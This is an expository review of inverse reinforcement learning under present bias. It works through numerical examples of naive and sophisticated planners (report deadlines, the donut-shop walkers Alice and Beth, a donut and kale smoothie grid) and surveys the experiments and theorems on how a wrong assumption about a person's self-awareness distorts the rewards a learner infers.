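Suppose each learner helps the person plan another month with the same choices. On the long-run view, the naive person should write the report in week 1, which would save them 10 compared with week 4. A learner that assumed sophistication would estimate this saving at less than 3, so it might not send a reminder. If the person were away for the first two weeks, the same learner would advise writing the report in week 4 rather than week 3. The person would then miss a film worth 13 to see one worth 8.

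A learner that assumes naivety makes a similar mistake with the coupon. The sophisticated person would gain 10 by waiting for the best film, but the learner would estimate the gain at 3 at most. It would therefore assign little value to reserving a seat for the last Saturday, although the person would gladly accept one.

Even a learner that knew the value of every film could give bad advice about the report. Suppose it can move the deadline to week 2 or week 3. If the deadline is week 3, the sophisticated person foresees that they would wait until then and miss the great film, so they write the report in week 1, while the naive person leaves it until week 3. If the deadline is week 2, both write it in week 2.

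A learner that assumes sophistication will therefore choose the week 3 deadline, and a naive person then loses 8 instead of 5. A learner that assumes naivety will choose week 2, and a sophisticated person then loses 5 instead of 3.

With the coupon, making other plans for week 3 helps both people. If the great film isn't available, each will wait for the best one. Kleinberg and colleagues use the same remedy in their model, removing the last temptation before the largest reward. A learner that knew the film values could recommend this without knowing the person's type, but one that had inferred that the best film was worth at most 6 would have much less reason to.

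### Partial naivety

A person who foresees only some of their present bias doesn't necessarily fall between the two extremes. Sarver keeps the original report and β at ½, and works out what happens as β̂ rises from ½ to 1.

| β̂ | What the person expects if they reach week 2 | What the person expects if they reach week 3 | When they write the report | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 8/13 (about 0.615) | To write it | To wait | Week 2 | 5 |
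| From 8/13 to just below 5/8 (0.625) | To wait | To write it | Week 1 | 3 |
| 5/8 or above | To write it | To write it | Week 4 | 13 |

The first threshold comes from week 3. The person expects to write the report then if its cost of 8 is no more than 13 × β̂. The second threshold comes from week 2, when someone who expects to write the report in week 3 compares 5 with 8 × β̂.

In the middle range, the person trusts themselves to write the report in week 3, but not in week 2. In week 1, waiting seems to mean missing the great film, a loss that feels like 4, so they write the report straight away. They get the best result of the three because they misjudge what they would do later. If they had let the first Saturday pass, they would have put the report off until week 4.

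As people become less aware of their bias, the completion date moves from week 2 to week 1 and then to week 4. A learner that treated early completion as a sign of self-knowledge would therefore rank the first two groups in the wrong order. It might also mistake the people who finish in week 1 for people with no present bias.

The middle range is less than 0.01 wide, partly because of the film values chosen. If the best film were worth 15 instead of 13, the range would run from about 0.533 to 0.625. Sarver is more doubtful about the example as a whole. In the longer version, the sophisticated person finishes in week 2 if the total number of weeks is even and in week 1 if it is odd, which Sarver finds a little strange. This may be partly because the schedule is fixed and fully known, since a related model with uncertain costs and no final deadline produces more natural behaviour.

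The coupon has only one threshold, at β̂ = 8/13. If β̂ is at or below it, the person expects to give in to the great film and uses the coupon in week 1. If β̂ is higher, they expect to hold out for the best film but end up going in week 3.

A learner unsure of the person's type might set β̂ halfway between the two extremes, at 0.75. This is also the right value for someone who foresees half of their bias, as the more accurate group of gym members did. But 0.75 is above every threshold in both examples, so the learner would predict the same dates as if it had assumed full naivety.

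## A walker who gives in to a donut shop, and one who walks around it

A completion date shows when someone acted but little about what they had planned, while a route through a town can show both what they did and what they planned. If someone sets off towards a cafe and ends up in a donut shop, their plan seems to have failed. Someone who takes a long detour around the same shop may have expected to give in if they passed it. Evans and colleagues built their model of present-biased planning around two such walkers, Alice and Beth.

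Alice and Beth live in a town with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. The shortest way to the cafe passes the farther of the two branches. Alice, who is naive, takes this road, turns off at the donut shop and eats there. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer road that avoids the shop and reaches the cafe.

### The term that separates the two types

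Evans and colleagues describe a walker's planning with two formulas that refer to each other. The first is the usual rule for noisy choice. At location s, the walker takes action a with probability

C(a; s, d) ∝ exp(α × EU(s, a, d))

EU stands for expected utility, which is how good the action looks once the walker has considered what will follow. The delay d is the number of steps ahead at which the walker imagines making the choice. The second formula gives the expected utility:

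EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

U(s, a) is the reward for taking action a at location s, and k is the steepness of the hyperbolic discounting. The last term is the average value of everything that follows, starting from the next location, s′, and the next action, a′. To calculate it, the walker has to predict a′ by applying the first formula to their future self.

The two types make this prediction with different delays:

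- The naive walker draws a′ from C(s′, d + 1).
- The sophisticated walker draws a′ from C(s′, 0).

With d + 1, the imagined future self still measures delay from today. The two types are otherwise the same. When either walker reaches a location, they choose with d = 0, so only the sophisticated walker's predictions are right.

### Alice's and Beth's choices in numbers

Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a meal can be tempting at first and regrettable afterwards. Suppose a donut brings 10 on arrival and −10 one step later, while the cafe meal brings −10 and then 20. Without discounting, the donut is worth 0 and the cafe meal 10. Let k = 1, as in the gym example. The donut shop on the way is 3 steps from the start, and the cafe is 6 steps away by the short road and 8 by the long one.

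From the start, the three outcomes are worth

- donut: 10/4 − 10/5 = 0.5
- cafe by the short road: −10/7 + 20/8 = 1.07
- cafe by the long road: −10/9 + 20/10 = 0.89.

Both walkers would therefore most like to reach the cafe by the short road. The next table shows how the values change along it.

| Steps walked | Donut | Cafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
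| 3, at the shop's door | 5.00 | 1.50 |

The ranking flips one step before the door. At the door, the donut is worth more than three times as much as the cafe.

At the start, Alice predicts her choice at the door using a delay of 3. This makes the donut worth 0.5 and walking past worth 1.07, so she expects to walk past and takes the short road. Beth uses a delay of 0, which makes the donut worth 5 and walking past worth 1.5, so she expects to go in. From the start, that donut is worth 0.5 to her and the long road is worth 0.89, so she takes the long road.

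The nearer donut branch lies in another direction. If it is 2 steps from the start, a donut there is worth 10/3 − 10/4 = 0.83, slightly less than Beth's detour is worth. If the branch were one step closer, the donut would be worth 1.67 and both walkers would go straight there.

These results don't depend on a specially convenient map. Evans, Stuhlmüller, Salvatier and Filan later wrote an online textbook, *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, with a street grid where the two donut branches are 4 and 5 steps away and the cafe is 7 or 9. With the same rewards and no penalty for walking, Alice and Beth would behave as before, although at the last corner the donut would be only slightly more attractive than the cafe (1.67 to 1.5).

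### Beth's detour, if the learner assumes she is naive

Suppose a learner is given k and the value of both meals, but wrongly assumes that Beth is naive. A naive walker would expect to get past the donut shop, so the long road would seem to offer the same meal two steps later. Under that assumption, the learner must explain why Beth chose the long road, valued at 0.89, over the short one, valued at 1.07.

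The learner could infer that Beth dislikes passing the shop. Passing it is 3 steps away when she sets out, so the dislike would count for a quarter of its size, and it must be at least 0.73 to make up the difference of 0.18. The learner would then have mistaken an attraction to donuts for an aversion to being near them. It could also infer that Beth likes something about the long road, such as a pleasant street 3 steps along it, which would also have to be worth at least 0.73.

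Revising the value of the cafe wouldn't help. A naive walker who values the meal enough to set out for it and go in on arrival would rather reach it in 6 steps than in 8.

The remaining explanation is noise. Let α = 5, and suppose that the walker chooses noisily both when setting out and at the donut shop's door, and allows for this when planning. The two types would then set out in these directions, with percentages rounded:

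| First choice | Sophisticated | Naive |
|---|---|---|
| Long road to the cafe | 53% | 26% |
| Short road to the cafe | 8% | 55% |
| Nearer donut branch | 40% | 19% |

A learner that assumes naivety predicts a detour on about a quarter of walks, so one detour would not be very surprising. Over many walks, though, Beth would take the long road twice as often as the learner predicted. To match her rates, it would have to infer that passing the shop lowers her reward by about 2.2. That is larger than 0.73 because the short road must now look as bad to the naive walker the learner assumes as it does to Beth, who expects to eat a donut if she takes it.

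A naive walker whose choices are very noisy might have a reason to take the detour. When α is below about 1.3, the walker expects to go into the donut shop by accident often enough to slightly prefer the detour, but at that level of noise it chooses almost at random.

With a dislike of 2.2, the naive model gives exactly the same probabilities as the correct one for all three first choices. It also correctly predicts that anyone who reaches the donut shop will almost certainly go in. More walks through the same town would therefore never reveal the mistake, but a day when the shop was shut could. Beth would usually take the short road that day, while a learner that had inferred a dislike of the street would expect her to keep going around.

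The learner would rightly recommend the detour when the shop is open, because it knows that a present-biased walker would stop for a donut. But it would still send Beth the long way when the shop is shut, to avoid something it wrongly thinks she dislikes. It might also warn her on ordinary days about a temptation she has already planned around.

A learner that assumed no present bias at all would make a worse mistake. It would think Beth could reach the cafe by either road, so it would value the detour only as a way to avoid an unpleasant street. If the detour took more effort than avoiding the street seemed to justify, the learner would recommend the short road, and Beth would eat a donut worth 0 instead of a meal worth 10.

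### Alice's stop, if the learner assumes she is sophisticated

Suppose a learner correctly assumes that Alice is naive and knows every reward except the later benefit of the cafe, which is really 20. The learner can infer from her walk that this benefit is between 18.1 and 37.5. If it were lower, the cafe wouldn't have looked better from a distance than a donut, and she would have gone to the nearer donut branch. If it were higher, she would have resisted when she reached the door of the donut shop on her way to the cafe.

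Evans and colleagues found the same pattern when they let the learner infer both meals' rewards. In its estimates for Alice, the most plausible combinations had the cafe worth more than the donut, but not by too much.

A learner that assumes sophistication must conclude that Alice knew she would eat at the farther branch, yet passed up an identical donut one step closer. No value for the cafe can explain this, because even if the cafe were worthless, the nearer donut would still come out ahead, by 0.83 to 0.5.

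The learner could explain Alice's choice by inferring that the donuts aren't identical. If it knows the cafe's true value, it must conclude that the farther branch is worth more than the detour when judged from the start, which requires an immediate reward above 11.6 instead of 10. It would then mistake Alice's planning error for a preference for that branch's donuts.

The learner could also infer that Alice doesn't know about the nearer branch or thinks it is shut. That alone doesn't explain her choice in the worked example, because a sophisticated walker who knew only about the farther branch would still choose to detour to the cafe, by 0.89 to 0.5. The learner must also lower its estimate of the cafe's later benefit to below 16.1. It then gets Alice's knowledge wrong and underrates the meal she had set out to eat.

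Noise could again explain the choice, but less plausibly than for Beth, because a sophisticated walker with α = 5 takes the short road only 8 per cent of the time.

These explanations would lead to different advice. A learner that thought Alice preferred the farther branch would recommend it. One that thought she hadn't heard of the nearer branch would tell her about it, but she would ignore the tip because she would be setting out for the cafe. A learner that knew she was naive would suggest the long road. Taking it would be worth 10 to her on the long-run view, but she would need some persuading because she expects to walk past the shop.

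### Inferring the type together with the rewards

Evans and colleagues have their learner infer the walker's type along with four other unknowns: the walker's beliefs about the town, rewards, k and α. The type can be non-discounting, naive or sophisticated. The learner starts with independent uniform priors over limited ranges and uses Bayes' rule to infer all five unknowns jointly. It divides the continuous quantities into a grid and calculates the probability of the observed walk for every combination of values. The program is written in WebPPL, a language for probabilistic models, and the two planners are short functions within it.

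Suppose the learner is given the rewards in the worked example and an α of 5, and starts by assigning equal probability to the two present-biased types. Alice's road has a probability of 55 per cent if she is naive and 8 per cent if she is sophisticated, so after one walk the learner assigns an 88 per cent probability to her being naive. Beth's detour is weaker evidence, with a probability of 53 per cent if she is sophisticated and 26 per cent if she is naive. After one detour, the learner assigns a 67 per cent probability to her being sophisticated. Five detours in a row would raise this to about 97 per cent.

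That confidence depends on which rewards the learner's model includes. If the model included a dislike of passing the shop, a naive walker with a dislike of 2.2 would explain any number of detours as well as a sophisticated walker with no such dislike. In the examples of Evans and colleagues, the unknown rewards come from the restaurants, so the learner can't infer a dislike of passing the shop. This restriction is reasonable in a town of restaurants, but it is part of the reason the learner identifies Beth as sophisticated. A learner that infers self-awareness as well as rewards may still be unable to separate the two using the data.

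The walk also gives information about k. If the cafe were valuable enough, or k low enough, Beth could have taken the short road and walked past the shop. If the cafe were worth too little, she would have gone straight for a donut. Evans and colleagues found that the detour was most plausible when the cafe's value and the strength of discounting were in balance. In the worked example, where the rewards are fixed, Beth prefers the detour only when k is between about 0.43 and 1.15.

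Evans points out in a 2015 doctoral thesis, *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences*, that preferences are harder to learn when a person may have false beliefs as well as inefficient plans. Suppose the noodle shop near Beth's road is shut, and the learner doesn't know whether Beth is aware of this. She may have set out for noodles, found the door locked and settled for the cafe. Her walk suggests that she likes noodles a lot if the learner thinks she was confident the shop was open, but the walk gives no information about noodles if the learner thinks she knew it was shut.

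### Watching someone put a task off

A learner can use the same approach to update its estimates while a person is still acting. In one of the textbook's examples, a person has ten days to do a task and leaves it until the last moment. Working has a utility of -1, each day of waiting reduces the eventual reward by 0.1, and the learner must infer the size of that reward from watching the person. The textbook compares a learner that assumes the person has no present bias with one that also allows for naive hyperbolic discounting.

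With two days left, the first learner puts almost all its probability on the person not caring enough about the task to do it. It assigns a probability of 0.005 to the person doing it at the last minute. The second learner assigns about 0.2. That probability isn't higher because the person may be unbiased and uninterested, or may discount future rewards so steeply that they won't do the task even at the final deadline.

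When the person does the work after all, the first learner sharply revises its estimates. It now infers that the reward is far above the cost and that the person is extremely erratic, since they passed up a good option day after day. The second learner also raises its estimate of the reward but hardly changes its estimate of the noise, because it infers that the person wanted the task done and kept expecting to do it soon.

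In a conference talk, Evans and colleagues gave the example of someone who promises to comment on a friend's paper but never does. The person does nothing for a week, and each day of delay carries a tiny penalty. An unbiased person would either do the work promptly or not promise. A learner that assumes no present bias must therefore attribute the promise to noise, and it infers that the person places little value on helping. A learner that allows for naive discounting infers a higher value, though still a low one, because steep discounting could explain some of the inaction.

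The biased planners in both comparisons are all naive. The comparisons therefore show what a learner gains by allowing for present bias, but not what it loses by misjudging how well people know their own bias. A sophisticated person might do the task early to avoid putting it off, and these learners could attribute that only to a lack of bias, a large reward or noise.

### How people explain the same walks

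To check whether their model's inferences were sensible, Evans and colleagues showed people maps of the walks and asked them what was going on. The team surveyed hundreds of people through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, according to *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, a Future of Life Institute profile (Kumar, 2016). They treated human judgement as a gold standard, at least for simple everyday situations, because algorithms for learning preferences were still primitive.

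The first experiment had 120 participants in two groups. Both groups saw two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the vegetarian cafe, and knew that the walker had accurate information about the town. One group then saw Alice's walk and the other saw Beth's. Participants used a scale of 1 to 3 to score four explanations, which the researchers had chosen from the most common answers in a pilot study.

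The possible explanations for Alice were that the donut had tempted her, that she wanted variety, that she preferred donuts and that the cafe was too far away. Temptation scored highest. For Beth, they were that she was avoiding temptation, wanted variety, preferred the walk or wanted to try the noodle shop. Avoiding temptation scored highest. So people tended not to make the mistake of the learner that assumes naivety, which can only explain Beth's detour by something about the streets. But people had help, because the earlier walks had already shown them what she liked and avoiding temptation was on the list.

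The second experiment removed this help. Participants saw no earlier walks and didn't know whether the walker was well informed. On Alice's map, the two donut branches might differ in quality, and on Beth's, the noodle shop was shut. Thirty-one people explained Alice's walk and 40 explained Beth's, in their own words. The researchers sorted the answers into categories that matched properties in the model:

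- The walker doesn't know the nearer donut branch is open, which the model represents as a belief below 0.15 that it is.
- The walker wrongly thinks the noodle shop is open, represented as a belief above 0.85.
- The walker prefers the farther donut branch to the nearer one.
- The walker is naive, for Alice's walk, or sophisticated, for Beth's.

Few answers fell outside these categories. For both walks, the model and the participants agreed on the three most plausible properties. Both also ranked false beliefs and simple preferences above present bias.

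The model ranks properties by the average probability of the observed walk over everything else that might be true of the walker, including every possible set of rewards. Knowing that Beth is sophisticated doesn't make her detour likely, because most sophisticated walkers would do something else. In the worked example, with k = 1, she takes the detour only if the later benefit of the cafe is between 19.4 and 37.5. Below that range she would go to the nearer donut branch, and above it she could safely pass the farther one. A false belief that the noodle shop is open explains the walk under a wider range of rewards, because anyone who holds it and likes noodles enough will head towards the shop.

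A low rank therefore reflects how weakly one walk supports an explanation that works only with particular rewards, rather than a low prior probability of present bias. The participants may have had simpler reasons, since a closed noodle shop on the map makes it easy to suppose that the walker didn't know it was closed. The contrast with the first experiment is useful for a reward learner because it suggests that evidence about what the walker knows and usually likes can make an ambiguous detour recognisable as an attempt to avoid temptation.

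In the third experiment, fifty people judged a walker's preference instead of explaining the walker's behavior. They saw the same walker on three occasions, including one with a closed road. The walker ate at the donut chain twice and at the vegetarian cafe once, on a walk identical to Beth's. A learner that counted choices would infer that the walker preferred donuts. A version of the model without present bias infers the same, but it has to treat the cafe visit as noise, which leaves it very unsure about what the walker will do next.

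The full model gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the cafe, and a higher one when Evans and colleagues assigned a lower prior probability to large amounts of noise. The single detour can outweigh two donuts because a walker has little reason to go out of their way to reach a cafe they like less, while the donuts are compatible with preferring the cafe. In the worked example, if Beth's long road were closed, she would expect to give in on the short one and would go straight to the nearer branch, even though the cafe is worth 10 more to her without discounting.

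Of the 50 participants, 54 per cent thought the walker preferred the cafe. Evans and colleagues give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 7 percentage points either way, which includes an even split. With one answer per person, the usual calculation gives about 14 points either way, and 7 is closer to a single standard error. The result is reasonable evidence that people don't just count meals, since donut meals outnumbered cafe meals two to one, but poor evidence that most people would say the walker preferred the cafe.

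The closeness of 54 and 59 also means little, because 54 is the percentage of people who chose the cafe and 59 is one learner's percentage confidence in that answer. If every participant had been 59 per cent confident and had given their best guess, all of them would have chosen the cafe.

The agreement in all three experiments shows that the model uses the same kinds of explanation as people do, such as temptation, ignorance and taste. This is evidence against learners that explain choices only by taste and noise. It doesn't show that the inferred rewards are correct, because Alice and Beth are just paths drawn on a map, with no real preferences to check the answers against. People who watch a real stranger walk around a donut shop could all agree on the reason and still be wrong. Their judgements might also be least reliable where they would be most useful to the learner, since observers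 may misjudge other people's foresight just as people misjudge their own.

Evans and colleagues' priorities for later work were to find an alternative to human judgement and to use more realistic settings. The project summary that Kumar reproduces proposed a better check: comparing the algorithm's inferences from real choices with people's own judgements about their preferences. A simulation can't replace that comparison, but its rewards are known. Later researchers have used the same two types of planner in such simulations, including one with a choice between a donut and a kale smoothie, where they deliberately made the learner assume the wrong type.

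## A donut, a kale smoothie and a direct test of the wrong assumption

In *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, Peysakhovich (2019) simulated two types of planner and fitted each type's behaviour with the other type's model. The planners walk around a grid with a donut and a kale smoothie, similar to the donut town of Evans and colleagues. Each planner has an impulsive system and a deliberate one instead of discounting hyperbolically, and the labels "naive" and "sophisticated" describe only the impulsive system.

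### A person with two systems

System 1, the impulsive system, gets a reward of 1 from the donut and 0 from the smoothie. System 2, the deliberate one, gets −1 from the donut and 1 from the smoothie. Peysakhovich assumes that system 2's rewards reflect what the person really wants. System 2 makes the choices, but overriding system 1 has a control cost, equal to a parameter ψ times the reward that system 1 loses.

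If both snacks are within reach, the donut is worth −1 to the person and the smoothie is worth 1 − ψ, so they take the smoothie only if ψ is at most 2. If they are choosing a snack for tomorrow, system 2 multiplies the rewards by 0.99 and system 1 multiplies them by 0.6. The donut is then worth −0.99 and the smoothie 0.99 − 0.6ψ, so they choose the smoothie if ψ is at most 3.3. Someone with a ψ of 3 would therefore eat a donut today and order a smoothie for tomorrow, which is the same reversal that present bias produces. In the simulation ψ is 5, so the person chooses the smoothie only when deciding at least two steps ahead.

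### What "naive" means here

A naive system 1 predicts that its own preferences will determine the person's choices from the next step onwards, ignoring that system 2 will overrule it. A sophisticated system 1 correctly predicts what the person will do. In both versions, system 2 correctly predicts the person's later choices and their control costs.

Ordinary naivety is a mistake about oneself. *Naivete about Temptation and Self-Control* (Ahn, Iijima and Sarver, 2020) models it with control costs. A naive person in this model underestimates how tempting things will be. Suppose a donut will be available at lunch tomorrow, and the person can pay to have a smoothie available too. The donut will tempt them with a strength of 5, but they expect 1. Ignoring discounting, they expect to resist at a cost of 1, which would make lunch worth 0 instead of −1, so they would pay up to 1 for the smoothie.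 At lunch they eat the donut anyway, just as they did not use the gym membership.

Neither of Peysakhovich's planners would make this mistake. With ψ above 2, the person knows they wouldn't drink the smoothie, so they won't pay for it. The simulation's results therefore apply to ordinary naivety about present bias only by analogy.

### Stopping early or late

Peysakhovich explains the difference between the two versions with a small example. A person can stop or go at each of two steps, and gets a donut if they go both times. If ψ is ½, resisting the donut at the second step has a value of −0.5 and eating it has a value of −1, so the person would stop there. This leaves open whether they would already stop at the first step.

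| Plan | Control cost with a naive system 1 | Control cost with a sophisticated system 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first step | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Go, then stop at the second step | 0.50 | 0.30 |

At the first step, a naive system 1 expects a donut one step later, which it values at 0.6. Stopping now means giving up that donut, at a control cost of 0.30. If the person goes on, system 1 will have to give up a donut that is immediately available, at a control cost of 0.5, or slightly less after system 2's discounting. The person therefore stops at once. A sophisticated system 1 knows there will be no donut under either plan, so stopping early adds no control cost and the person has no reason to hurry.

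The same reasoning explains the routes on the grid. With a naive system 1 and a ψ of 5, each step away from the donut carries a penalty of 1.15 if the donut is three moves away, but only 0.25 if it is six moves away. The person keeps far from the donut to reduce these penalties. With a sophisticated system 1, every route to the smoothie carries the same total penalty, so the person detours only as far as needed to avoid giving in.

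Peysakhovich describes this second route as passing exactly one step from the donut, but the stated settings suggest it passes slightly farther away. From two moves away, the donut is worth −0.99 + 5 × 0.6 = 2.01 and the smoothie at most 1, so the person would turn back for the donut. From three moves away, the donut is worth 0.82, and they would continue to the smoothie unless it was more than 20 moves away. "One step" may mean one step outside the area where they would give in.

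The naive version thus keeps farthest from the donut, whereas Alice, who was naive in the ordinary sense, walked right up to the shop.

The two versions probably also differ in more than what system 1 expects. *Timing and Self-Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2012) had already modelled an impulsive self that ignores later self-control. It found that if control costs are proportional to what that self gives up, correcting its expectations does not change the person's choices. Peysakhovich's control costs are proportional too, but the two versions discount them differently. In the table, resisting at the second step has a control cost of 0.5 at the time. At the first step, the naive version multiplies this by 0.99 and the sophisticated version by 0.6, and the same is true of later control costs on the grid. A learner that assumes the wrong version is therefore also wrong about how much weight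 the person gives to future control costs.

### Fitting each type with each model

For each type of planner, Peysakhovich generated 50 noisy paths, which could start on any square except the two with snacks. The noise was slight. In the earlier notation, α was 100, so the odds against choosing an option worse by 0.05 were about 150 to 1. Peysakhovich then fitted three models to each set of paths by maximum likelihood, which means finding the rewards that make the observed paths most probable. One model assumed a rational person with a single set of rewards, one assumed a naive system 1, and one assumed a sophisticated system 1. All three used the true discount factors. The results are averages over 16 repetitions.

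| Model the learner uses | Paths from the naive version | Paths from the sophisticated version |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Wrong: the person likes donuts | Wrong: the person likes donuts |
| Naive system 1 | Correct: only system 1 likes donuts | Wrong, as with the rational model |
| Sophisticated system 1 | Order of preferences correct | Correct: only system 1 likes donuts |

The rational model fails because on some paths the person starts near the donut and eats it. A rational person who disliked donuts would walk away, so the model can't explain these paths by giving the donut a low value. If the model uses system 2's discount factor of 0.99, a few extra steps barely change a snack's value, so the model also has to give the two snacks almost equal values to explain why people who start a little farther away choose the smoothie.

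This would lead to bad advice. Peysakhovich imagines a designer who must decide whether to give the person a donut or nothing. The rational model favours the donut, even though its reward for system 2 is −1. Knowing system 2's rewards isn't enough to give good advice either. If both snacks are within reach, telling the person to resist the donut would leave them with the smoothie's reward of 1 minus a control cost of 5. That total of −4 is worse than the −1 from eating the donut. Taking the donut away would leave them with the smoothie's reward of 1 and no control cost.

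### Why one mistake may be worse than the other

Peysakhovich does not explain why the two mismatches produce different results. One possible explanation is that they push the estimate of system 1's desire for donuts in opposite directions.

In the naive model, it is hard to walk near a donut without eating it. The sophisticated version's paths still pass fairly close to the donut, so the naive model, when fitted to them, can infer that resisting was easy because system 1 doesn't want donuts much. The remaining explanation for why people who start near the donut eat it is that system 2 likes donuts, which is the same mistake the rational model makes.

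When the sophisticated model is fitted to the naive version's paths, the wide detours suggest that the person would give in even from some distance away, so the model can overestimate how much donuts tempt system 1. This exaggerates the conflict between the systems but leaves system 2 preferring the smoothie. If this interpretation is right, the estimated donut reward for system 1 should be too low in the first mismatch and too high in the second.

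On this grid, assuming sophistication is safer when it is unclear whether the person is naive or sophisticated, at least if the learner only has to infer which snack they prefer. Neither assumption was safer for the report and the coupon, and assuming sophistication may still be a bad choice for someone who, like Alice, is naive about their own present bias.

### How much the simulation can establish

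Peysakhovich simulated only one grid and one combination of discount factors and control cost, so the asymmetry may not be general. With a lower ψ, the person would resist the donut from closer up, and the paths would contain less of the donut-eating that causes errors in the rational model. A different grid could also change how often the two types take different routes.

Getting the order right is also only a modest success, because a learner could rank the snacks correctly and still badly misjudge how long a detour, or how high a price, the smoothie was worth. The review version of the paper, *Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2*, plots the estimated rewards on a scale from −4 to 4, although the true ones all lie between −1 and 1. The size of system 1's rewards is especially hard to establish because they affect behaviour only after being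 multiplied by ψ, so doubling them and halving ψ would produce exactly the same paths.

Search methods for fitting the models that improved the estimates a little at a time got stuck on very poor answers, so Peysakhovich used differential evolution, which keeps a pool of candidate answers and combines them. Each two-system model recovered the right preferences from its own type's paths, which suggests that the search generally worked. But it could still have failed on the mismatched paths, and some of the error there would then come from the search rather than the wrong assumption.

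Peysakhovich finds the naive version more psychologically plausible but leaves the choice between the two to experiments. If people do resemble the naive version, the milder mismatch is the one that matters in practice.

### Later two-system models

No one seems to have published a replication of the cross-fitting, but researchers have used similar models to study online platforms. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022), a person scrolls through a series of items. If an item appeals to system 1, the person automatically goes on to the next, and otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. The paper calls system 2 sophisticated and system 1 naive, so both labels apply to the same person. System 2 foresees the automatic scrolling and may refuse to open the app, even if it would enjoy a short visit. Making the content more tempting can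 therefore lengthen sessions until the person suddenly quits, and a platform that measured only time spent would have no warning.

People may also change their behaviour because they know a system is learning from it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users whose system 2 decides whether to watch something and whose system 1 decides for how long. Suppose a user watches each tempting video for ten minutes and each video they value for five. The user must turn down more than half of the tempting videos before an algorithm that maximises viewing time will show the valued ones instead. This is worth doing only for users who look far enough ahead, but a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, greatly reduces how far ahead they need to look.

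A better model of planning does not always change the inferred rewards. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) let the number of steps people plan ahead vary with the situation. Their model correctly predicted 65 per cent of the actions of 52 people crossing a simulated street and 72 per cent of those of 47 people driving on a simulated highway. A standard method that assumes unlimited planning predicted 55 and 63 per cent. The two methods still inferred similar rewards. However, planning only a few steps ahead is different from misjudging one's own bias, and the participants' true rewards were unknown.

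Another approach is to collect evidence that depends less on planning. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) uses people's ratings as well as their choices to separate an item's lasting value from its temptation. It assumes that people give more weight to lasting value when they rate something than when they choose it. In simulations, its recommender served users better than ones based on clicks or ratings alone. The simulated users choose one item at a time without planning ahead, so they have no foresight for the learner to misjudge. On Peysakhovich's grid, a low rating after eating the donut would be evidence that system 2 disliked it, whichever version of system 1 the learner assumed.

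## Simulated agents in grid worlds, and theorems on how large the error can be

Peysakhovich's cross-fit used a single grid, which is too little to show how much error a wrong observation model usually causes. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, simulated naive and sophisticated agents on thousands of random grids. Their learners ignored present bias altogether rather than confusing the two types, so the results show the effect of a cruder mistake. Other researchers have proved theorems about how far inferred rewards can be from the true ones when the observation model is wrong. Some are reassuring and others alarming, largely because they use different measures of error and allow different rewards.

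### Present-biased agents on random grids

Each grid was 14 by 14 squares, seven of which had a reward or a penalty. An agent could move in four directions or stay put, and some moves sent it sideways by accident. Shah and colleagues adapted the naive and sophisticated present-biased planners from Evans and colleagues. As in the donut town, the naive agent could give in to a small reward near its route, while the sophisticated one took a detour to avoid it.

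For each type of agent, a learner received 8,000 demonstrations. Each demonstration contained the agent's choice at every square of a grid, including squares the agent might never have reached, which is a more complete record than anyone has of a real person.

The researchers scored the inferred rewards by letting an optimal planner act on them and measuring how much true reward it collected, as a percentage of the maximum. The table gives averages over ten runs. The exact planner in the first column assumes the agent chooses almost optimally. The other columns use a neural network that approximates planning. The researchers trained it to imitate an optimal agent, an unbiased but noisy agent, or the actual agent on 7,000 grids whose rewards they supplied.

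| Agent | Exact planner, assumes near-optimal choice | Network, assumes optimal choice | Network, assumes noise but no bias | Network, learns the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 98.1% | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% |
| Naive | 96.1% | 86.4% | 74.4% | 91.1% |
| Sophisticated | 96.7% | 87.5% | 77.1% | 91.8% |
| Unbiased, noisy | 8.7% | 8.5% | 90.7% | 91.4% |
| Naive, noisy | 47.7% | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% |
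| Sophisticated, noisy | 48.0% | 51.5% | 74.5% | 98.8% |

When the agents chose without noise, ignoring present bias lowered the exact planner's score by only about 2 percentage points. Replacing the exact planner with the network lowered the score by about 11 points, and learning the bias recovered less than half of that. Shah and colleagues concluded that learning a bias from data helps, but by less than approximate planning hurts. The size of the loss from approximate planning is now mainly of historical interest, since they used a 2016 network design and expected better ones to follow.

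With noisy present-biased agents, the exact planner earned less than half of the possible reward. Present bias alone can't explain this, because the exact planner did far worse with agents that were noisy but unbiased. The network that allowed for noise gives a fairer estimate of how much reward is lost by ignoring present bias. Its score fell from 90.7 per cent with unbiased agents to 77.3 with naive ones and 74.5 with sophisticated ones.

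Learning the bias raised both scores above 98 per cent, but the learner needed the true rewards for 7,000 similar tasks. Without any known rewards, a network that started as an optimal planner and then adapted to the agent earned between 76 and 83 per cent, depending on the training method.

### Why finding the best square can be enough

Shah and colleagues suggest that scores are high in the noiseless rows because an agent can stay on a square and keep collecting its reward. A learner that identifies the best square can go there and stay, whatever it believes about the other six. Even a learner that ignores present bias can identify the best square if the agent it observes eventually reaches it.

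The learner can therefore score well despite errors like those in the earlier examples. Suppose a sophisticated agent walks around a small reward, and the learner infers that it is a penalty. An optimal planner using the learner's rewards would still go to the best square and lose almost no reward. The mistake would cause a large loss only if something blocked the way to the best square and the small reward was the next best option.

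The score also assumes that an unbiased planner walks the route. A naive person sent along the same route might stop at the first temptation. High scores are therefore better evidence about a robot that acts on someone's behalf than about an adviser whose advice the person has to carry out.

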